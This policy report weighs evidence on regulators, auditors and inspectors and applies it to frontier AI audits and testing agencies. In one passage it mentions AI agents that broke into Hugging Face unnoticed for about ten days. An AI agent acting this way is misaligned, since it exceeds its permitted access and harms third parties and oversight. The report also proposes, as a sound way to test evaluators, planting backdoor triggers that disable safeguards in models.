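| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 67% |

A single estimate requires an assumption about which risks were likely before looking at the record. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace initially treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 81 years without an explosion, it gives a 27% chance of one in the next 30. Someone who initially thought nuclear weapons were very safe would get a much lower number from the same history.

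According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1955 US Army report set the "acceptable" risk of an accidental explosion in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. At a constant risk of 1 in 125 a year, the chance of an accidental explosion over 81 years would be about 48%, so nobody could tell from the clean record alone whether the weapons were safer than that.

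Both assumptions behind the calculation are false. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, and the number of warheads has fallen steeply since 1986 while the number of nuclear-armed countries has grown. If the rate varies, the calculation still gives a limit on the average rate over the past 81 years, but the next 30 years could be safer or more dangerous.

The years aren't independent either. Of the 13 incidents, four happened in October and November 1962, and another four between 1979 and 1983. One crisis can put forces on alert and make the next misunderstanding more likely. It can also frighten leaders into taking precautions, as when the Cuban crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline.

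Safety records also have a survivorship problem, because only survivors can read them. If 100 identical planets each had a 3.6% yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, about five would still have people on them after 81 years. Those people would see the same perfect safety record as people on a planet where the risk was close to zero.

This objection is strong for a war with no survivors but weak for a single accidental explosion or a limited war, which millions of people would survive to record. Philosophers also disagree about how much the objection matters for a war with no survivors. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from history in the way that ordinary survivorship bias does.

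### Which records can settle the matter

| Technology | How much experience | What the record can support |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | About 5 billion boardings a year | The risk is very low and has fallen for half a century |
| Power reactors | About 20,000 reactor-years | Few deaths; about one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years |
| Pathogen laboratories | No worldwide count of the work or the accidents | Serious infections are rare in regulated American laboratories; the risk of a pandemic is unknown |
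| Nuclear weapons | 81 years | The average yearly risk was probably below about 3.6% |

Aviation's most obvious advantage is its large number of flights, but it has others. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, so the industry survives to learn from it. Crashes are also very hard to hide, and an outside body investigates them. Barnett's figures count deaths, which are the harm passengers worry about. Reactor statistics have most of these advantages, but with far fewer trials.

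Laboratories and nuclear weapons lack several of the conditions that make safety statistics useful. Counts of *Salmonella* infections are only indirect evidence of the risk of a pandemic, and the same is true of false alarms and nuclear war. In both fields, the people who know about mistakes usually decide whether to report them, and one failure could do more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

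Better rules could improve some of these records. If other countries required laboratories to report infections, as Canada does, they would have a more complete count. Governments could also release more of their old records of nuclear false alarms, which would at least show how often the safeguards were needed.

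## Experiments on inspectors, auditors and regulators

Safety statistics alone rarely show how much a regulator contributed. In a few industries, inspections or inspectors have been assigned to firms by chance or by a fixed timetable, so researchers can compare firms that are otherwise alike.

### The simplest model of enforcement

Economists often start with a firm that cares only about money. It obeys a rule if the penalty it expects for breaking the rule is larger than what it would save:

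*p* × *F* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and fines the firm, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of complying.

Suppose an AI developer has a turnover of €50 billion. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3% of that, or €1.5 billion, and a safeguard that the Act requires would cost €100 million. The developer will install the safeguard only if it thinks its chance of paying the full fine is above 100/1,500, or about 6.7%.

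This is harder than it sounds, because *p* covers several steps. Suppose officials have a 30% chance of noticing the missing safeguard and a 50% chance of then proving their case, and they set the fine at €500 million, a third of the maximum. The expected fine is 0.3 × 0.5 × €500 million, or €75 million. The developer would save money by breaking the rule.

Fines based on turnover are also smaller for smaller companies, while the cost of a safeguard may not be. For a developer with a turnover below about €3.3 billion, a 3% fine is less than €100 million, so a €100 million safeguard would cost more than the fine even if detection were certain. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to justify that expense by itself.

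The model leaves out any harm larger than the fine. If skipping the safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world €1 trillion, the expected harm is €1 billion, ten times the cost of the safeguard. The firm's calculation includes none of that harm unless victims can sue, and even then a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The experiments also leave out reputation. A company that breaks the rules may lose customers as well as money, and other companies take a regulator more seriously after it fines one of them. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that a fine for water pollution cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year. The fine deterred other plants almost as much as the plant that paid it. Penalties without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra fine reduced violations much more than an extra inspection did.

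Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but there are so few that all of them would hear about the first AI Act fine on the same day. Until the Commission imposes one, they can only guess at *p*. They may also have to guess how officials will treat them compared with their competitors. Kang and Silveira found that sewage treatment plants in California received different punishments for water-quality violations, and studied how far the regulator's own preferences explained the differences.

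Finally, the firm in the model knows it is breaking the rule. For about ten days in July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the threat of a fine could not have made it stop them during that time. A larger fine might persuade a company to monitor its agents more closely, but it might also discourage monitoring if anything the company finds could be used against it.

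### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has provided an unusually direct test of Weil's warning about developers that hire their own referees. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

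The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator certified each audit team every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

But the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements and have a laboratory analyze them, so some auditors were evidently making up at least some of the numbers.

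Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, mostly textile plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The other factories reported paying about 24,000 on average.
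- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was in the air and water. The difference was very large. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention:

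| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people.

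The factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened or punished factories that were only slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

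The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the rechecks, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and capping their readings shrinks it by about a third to a half. Two years may have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding.

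The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at about $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. They also wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor.

### More inspections or better ones

A regulator could also send its own inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tried this in Gujarat at about the same time. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and also chose at random where the extra visits went, but the factories complied only slightly more.

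The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose. When officials chose, they visited half the factories less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers modeled these choices and estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. So the officials had useful knowledge, although the study also found that their information about pollution was poor.

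This is evidence for trusting regulators' judgment, and it would not show up in a count of inspections. It also casts doubt on a common remedy for favoritism, which is to take choices away from officials. Random visits are harder to corrupt, but in Gujarat they wasted much of the inspectors' time.

Inspections themselves had more encouraging results in American workplaces. California's safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar businesses that were not inspected. Injuries fell by about 9% more at the inspected businesses, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% more. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

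The evidence is a little weaker than a randomized experiment would usually provide. The US Department of Labor's review rates it as moderate because the researchers did not have the agency's original list and had to pick the comparison businesses themselves. Some of those businesses may have been on the list but escaped a visit for a reason that also affected their injuries.

The same team later found a better test. From 2001 to 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect, and the team had records for 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarizes the first results. Being selected for inspection cut serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result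 narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07, where *p* here means the probability of a difference this large by chance alone).

The journal version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that inspections led to an estimated 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The earlier estimate covered a different period. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected for inspection were also inspected within three years, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect. Inspections seem to prevent some injuries, probably between 4% and 9%.

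Even on the lower estimate, inspections look like good value. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to help choose workplaces. A simpler rule, visiting the workplaces likely to have the most injuries, would have done nearly as well.

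### The same bank under two examiners

American banking shows how much the choice of inspector can matter, which the studies of factories and workplaces mostly do not examine. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the mid-1990s the two have usually alternated every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Each grades the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern) under the same rules.

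Federal and state examiners take turns grading some banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used grades from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed this by raising grades more often. A bank's grade might fall from 1 to 2 under a federal examiner and return to 1 under a state examiner the next year, even though the bank hadn't changed much.

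The larger the gap between the two examiners' grades for a bank, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the state examiners missed or excused real problems, rather than that the stricter examiners were wrong. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is weaker evidence, because state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, and a bad local economy can make banks fail however strictly they are supervised.

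Agarwal and colleagues also found that concern for the local economy was the most important cause of leniency, followed by a lack of money and trained staff. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of getting jobs there. This is mildly reassuring about bodies such as UK AISI, where some testers used to work for developers, although a future job at an AI company may be much more tempting than one at a small bank.

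Only banks with a grade of 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and those in the study were mostly small, so the sample leaves out the banks that most people would worry about. The examiners still disagreed about healthy banks with ordinary loans, despite decades of experience and a shared manual. They disagreed most about the grade for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. Deciding whether an AI developer's safety plan is adequate is more like grading a bank's management than counting its unpaid loans.

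Federal regulators are not always stricter than state ones. In AI, for example, the binding American rules come from states. The finding about local economies suggests that officials tend to be softer on an industry whose troubles would hurt the people they answer to. If so, British or European testers may find it easier than American ones to fail an American model.

Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined a bank in the same period. Congress let them take turns to reduce banks' paperwork, and supervision became more lenient as a result. Governments that plan to share AI testing run the same risk if one country's institute saves money by accepting another's results instead of running its own tests. Joint tests, like those the American and British institutes ran in 2024, keep the stricter examiner involved.

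### Reactors under new owners

An owner's incentives can matter as much as the inspector. When some American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with government-controlled prices sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, and others expected better management.

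*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how several measures of safety changed at reactors that price-regulated utilities sold to independent owners and at reactors that were not sold. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. A likely reason is that an independent owner earns nothing while its reactor is shut, so a fault that stops the reactor is expensive even if nobody is hurt. A price-regulated utility was more likely to be able to pass that cost on to its customers.

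The states did not choose reactors at random, so something else about the sold plants may explain their improvement. None of the reactors melted down before or after the sales, so the study measures smaller problems. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman pointed out that the reactors are aging and some may struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant in three years has less future income to protect.

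Still, the result counts against assuming that a profit-seeking owner will be more careless. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether unsafe behavior also interrupts the developer's income. It did for Anthropic in June, when a government order took Fable 5 offline. The break-in at Hugging Face was different, because the model mainly responsible had no paying customers and the first costs fell on another company.

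### Designing an audit for frontier AI

The Gujarat experiment offers a way to compare the arrangements that governments and scholars have proposed for AI, mainly by who chooses the auditor and what the auditor loses by being wrong.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What happens if the checker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The regulator could strike it off, but rarely looked closely |
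| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A recheck may expose it, and its pay falls |
| White House accord | The developer | No announced penalty |
| EU code of practice | Usually the developer | The AI Office can ask questions or test the model itself |
| Ball's licensed certifiers | The developer | It could lose its license |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | The developer buys a policy | The insurer pays for the harm, up to its limit |

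The accord's external auditors have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors had under the old system, and no regulator receives their reports. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory, but audits were also legally required in Gujarat.

Ball's proposal and California's SB 813 rely on government approval of the certifiers. Gujarat also had government-approved auditors, and they still passed hundreds of illegal readings. The power to cancel a license does not deter misconduct unless someone regularly checks the license holder's work. A licensing body could do this by repeating a share of each certifier's tests.

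Weil's insurers do have money at stake, but an insurer finds out it was too lenient only when there is an accident, whereas a Gujarat auditor could find out within a couple of weeks. Claims for common harms such as fraud would arrive fast enough for insurers to learn from them, but the first catastrophe might leave them no chance to apply what they learned.

The EU comes closest to having rechecks, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself. To get the effect seen in Gujarat, the Commission would need to use that power on a known share of models, including some that had already passed an outside evaluation. Using it only on suspected offenders would do little to keep outside evaluators honest.

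A full copy of the Gujarat design might have developers pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each new model. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests, and evaluators whose results held up would earn more. Some of the second team could come from the federally funded laboratories that the Federation of American Scientists suggests.

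Auditing a frontier model this way would be harder than auditing a textile factory. Only a handful of evaluators may be able to test the model, and some of them may already work for its developer in another role, leaving few to choose from. Developers also change their models so often that the second team might test a different system from the first, unless someone stored an exact copy. Factories in both groups of the Gujarat experiment knew when the auditor was coming and could pollute less that day. Similarly, a developer could give evaluators a more cautious version of its model than customers get.

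Another problem with a bonus for agreement is that two honest teams testing the same AI model can get very different results by chance, whereas two honest laboratories testing the same water will get similar numbers. Suppose each team gives the model ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and the model's true success rate is 50%. The standard deviation of the difference between their results is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 22 percentage points, so the bonus would mostly reward luck. With 100 attempts each, the standard deviation falls to about 7 points, but the tests cost ten times as much.

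A deeper difficulty in applying Gujarat's approach to AI is that its auditors knew what to measure, because the law named the pollutants and set a limit for each. An AI evaluator is often most useful when it finds a danger that nobody had listed, and paying evaluators for matching one another would discourage that. Part of the fee could reward unexpected findings that a second team reproduces.

Better audits would also accomplish little without a regulator that acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories, so their owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. No American official has clear legal authority to take comparable action when an AI model fails an audit.

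### Harms too rare to count

All of these studies measure things that happen often. Factories pollute every day, and thousands of workplaces together have enough injuries for researchers to detect a difference of a few percent. Bank failures are much rarer, but there were many after 2008. A catastrophe caused by AI would be a single event, so researchers would have no set of cases to average.

Suppose each frontier AI developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new kind of audit would halve it. An experiment to test this with the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 4,700 years of company activity in each group. With ten developers, five in each group, it would take more than 900 years.

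Inspectors who learn from common harms may also look in the wrong places for rare ones. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that are obeying the rules. This method also misses firms that hide their injuries and firms with dangerous conditions that have not yet hurt anyone badly, such as a chemical plant that has very few cuts and falls in the years before an explosion.

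Researchers can test whether inspectors and auditors notice problems and report them honestly, because checking and reporting happen at every audit. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this with AI by having a developer hide a known flaw, such as a trigger phrase that switches off the safeguards, in a copy of a model that goes only to evaluators. Twenty such trials would give a first estimate of how often each evaluator finds hidden flaws, though only for the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

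## The people in charge: expertise, judgement and preparation

Outsiders will have only indirect evidence of how skilled officials are until regulators start planting flaws in models to test the evaluators. For now, outsiders can look at whom the agencies hire, how accurately officials judge uncertain facts, and how governments coped with earlier emergencies.

### Staff and pay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 94 power reactors and had about 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s. That is about 30 people per reactor, although some of them deal with fuel plants or with radioactive material in hospitals. AI testing bodies are far smaller:

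| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Perhaps 30 | $10 million |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | About 40 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million |
| NRC | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion |
| FAA, aviation safety staff only | More than 7,000 | More than $1.5 billion |

The figure for CAISSI is an estimate based on its budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee there at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if the center bought no computing time. A government loan added about $5 million a year, but only through fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

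IFP calculates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it, and $26 million a year for a minimal version of that work. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million. IFP based its estimate partly on staffing at UK AISI, and so partly assumed that Britain has the right number of people.

AI testers may not need nearly as many staff as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because there are only a few frontier developers and a good test can be run on many models. But they have to examine a new system every few months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

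Pay is a bigger obstacle. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported late that year that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times as much. NIST can pay some senior researchers above the ordinary scale, but nowhere near $1.5 million. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000.

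UK AISI has still managed to recruit. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), describes a team with direct experience of frontier AI, "drawn from around the world". A director can be expected to praise his staff, so the institute's published tests are better evidence of their skill. The tests show that some capable people will accept much lower pay for interesting work in government.

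CAISSI requires US citizenship, and its staff work in person at offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The citizenship rule makes sense for national security work, but it excludes many of the immigrants who do AI research in the United States. At the end of September, after a summer of control incidents, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

### Moving between government and industry

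In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. It replaced him while he was still completing the paperwork to start, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

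Unlike most officials, Burns knew from the inside how frontier labs work. He had also worked for a company the administration was then fighting, which could raise doubts about his independence.

Three more of the center's senior people may be leaving for the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that they would move there and answer to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Kratsios had told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026), but the move would take three experienced people out of a very small organization.

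People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic the same year. Former officials can tell a company what regulators need to see, and the chance of a well-paid job later may persuade a talented person to spend three years in government first.

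Officials may go easy on a company they hope to join. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this among state bank examiners. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Barring government AI testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation but would also put off some of the people governments most need.

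### How well security officials judge uncertainty

Technical staff usually don't make the final decision about a dangerous model. In June that decision involved the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and White House officials, who had to judge evidence they could not check themselves.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries who were studying at four defense colleges. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't just reflect people who enjoy such tests.

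The officials were much too confident:

| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% likely | 32% |
| 90% likely | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Even when they gave a statement a 0% or 100% chance, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the truth:

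(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. If the statements they give 90% are true 57% of the time, their average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The officials' average score was 0.28, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Almost all (96%) would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

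Brief training improved the officials' scores. Friedman gave a random group an explanation, which took about two minutes to read, of how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the training closed about two-fifths of the gap. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

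The officials also tended to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official may therefore lean towards yes whether asked "Is this model dangerous?" or "Is this model safe?" It would be better to ask for the probabilities of both at the same time.

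These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit made as part of their normal work, and found that the analysts were not confident enough. So good procedures can probably correct much of the overconfidence, but they take time, and the officials who shut down Fable had about a day.

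### What Tetlock found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worst, and those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better.

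His later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Some of them, whom he called superforecasters, were very accurate year after year. An hour of training improved people's forecasts, and combining many forecasts helped further. The volunteers as a whole were still somewhat overconfident. Friedman notes that events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, which is much better than the officials he studied.

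Forecasting is partly a skill that governments can look for and teach. But Tetlock's forecasters mostly answered questions that would be settled within about a year, and they learned from the results. Forecasters get no such feedback on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in various global risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened with AI:

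| What AI did | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts.

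Later surveys followed the same pattern. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

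GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15, which is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commented that earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Another forecast nearly came true while people were still answering the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

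A government that planned around the typical expert's forecast would therefore have prepared too late. This seems to have happened with CAISI's budget. IFP notes that officials prepared the $27 million request before Mythos came out.

It is harder to say what these errors mean for bigger questions. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI has reached human-level general ability. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050. Experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks may be underestimating it here too. But a model can improve faster on tests with clear answers than at jobs without them, so they may be underestimating progress by less here, or even overestimating it.

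Advisers' past accuracy on short-term questions, such as benchmark results a year ahead, doesn't help a minister much in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe, either. In the 2022 tournament, the people with the best short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others.

### Did preparation predict results in the pandemic?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, a few months before the Covid-19 pandemic tested the ranking.

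At first the index seemed misleading. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more Covid cases and deaths. The United States went on to record more than a million Covid deaths.

But reported deaths are a poor measure. A country that tests only one in ten of the people who die of Covid will report about a tenth of its Covid deaths, and countries with high scores tend to test more. They also tend to be richer and have older populations, and Covid was much more dangerous to old people. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusted for age. By that measure, countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States still did far worse than its score suggested. Some of the researchers had ties to the organizations behind the index, but the method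 is reasonable, and anyone can check the data.

A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, however, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates after adjusting for age and other factors. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

The studies measure different things, and a country can be good at keeping patients alive but bad at stopping infections. On balance, preparation probably helped somewhat, but a high score didn't guarantee a competent response. The index mostly measured what countries had, such as laboratories, plans and laws, and could not measure whether a president would follow the plans.

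### Rehearsals for an AI emergency

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises in 2024 in which about 150 people from government, companies and foreign agencies practiced responding to security incidents involving AI systems. It used the lessons in a guide, published in January 2025, that explains what information companies and agencies should share during an incident, though sharing is voluntary.

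Other exercises extend further into the future, such as Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games. Players often negotiated international agreements, but had trouble making them hold. Racing between teams made the simulated world less stable, and poor cybersecurity could undo a team's plans. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games and wrote the rules, so they are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how likely those problems are.

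IFP considers the federal government "largely unprepared" for the release of Mythos in April 2026, despite more than a year of warnings that such abilities were coming. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still didn't have access to Mythos, even though it had run the exercises and was responsible for helping protect power and water systems.

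IFP wants more money for CAISI, so it has a reason to stress how unready the government was. CISA's lack of access was still a serious failure, and better cybersecurity skills at the agency would not have fixed it. A useful exercise would have officials obtain a new model, get it onto a secure computer and decide who may use it, all within a time limit. An exercise in which everyone already has the model would miss the problem CISA had in April.

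### What surveys of trust can tell us

Public confidence is a poor guide to officials' expertise, judgement or preparation. Pew's 25-country survey asked people how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Most people probably can't name a regulator, so their answers may reflect whether they like their government in general.

The extremes in the survey suggest as much. Trust was highest in India, which had no law on frontier models, and lowest in Greece, where the EU's AI Act, the strongest such law in any democracy, applies. (Greeks may reasonably doubt that Brussels will enforce it well, but they have more law to rely on than Indians do.)

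Most Americans lack confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, but that doesn't show that CAISI's testers are bad at their jobs. To learn how many people believe that someone competent is overseeing AI, pollsters would have to ask a more specific question, such as "Does any government agency have to approve a new AI model before the public can use it?" They could then compare the answers with the law.

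The pandemic study in *The Lancet* suggests that trust can still affect how well a government performs. A hospital will probably disconnect a compromised AI system faster if it trusts the agency telling it to, whether or not the agency has earned that trust.

### Three reasons officials can fail

Poor results can come from people who lack skill, from skilled people who lack information or authority, or from skilled people facing a problem that nobody can solve yet. Hiring better staff fixes only the first of these problems.

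If officials lack skill, they should miss things that outsiders with the same access find. There is some evidence of this in AI, since Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable that government testers had not reported. But UK AISI and the American center have both found flaws that developers had missed, so their technical staff are clearly capable. The evidence of poor judgment is stronger for those who decide what to do with the findings, the kind of senior officials Friedman tested.

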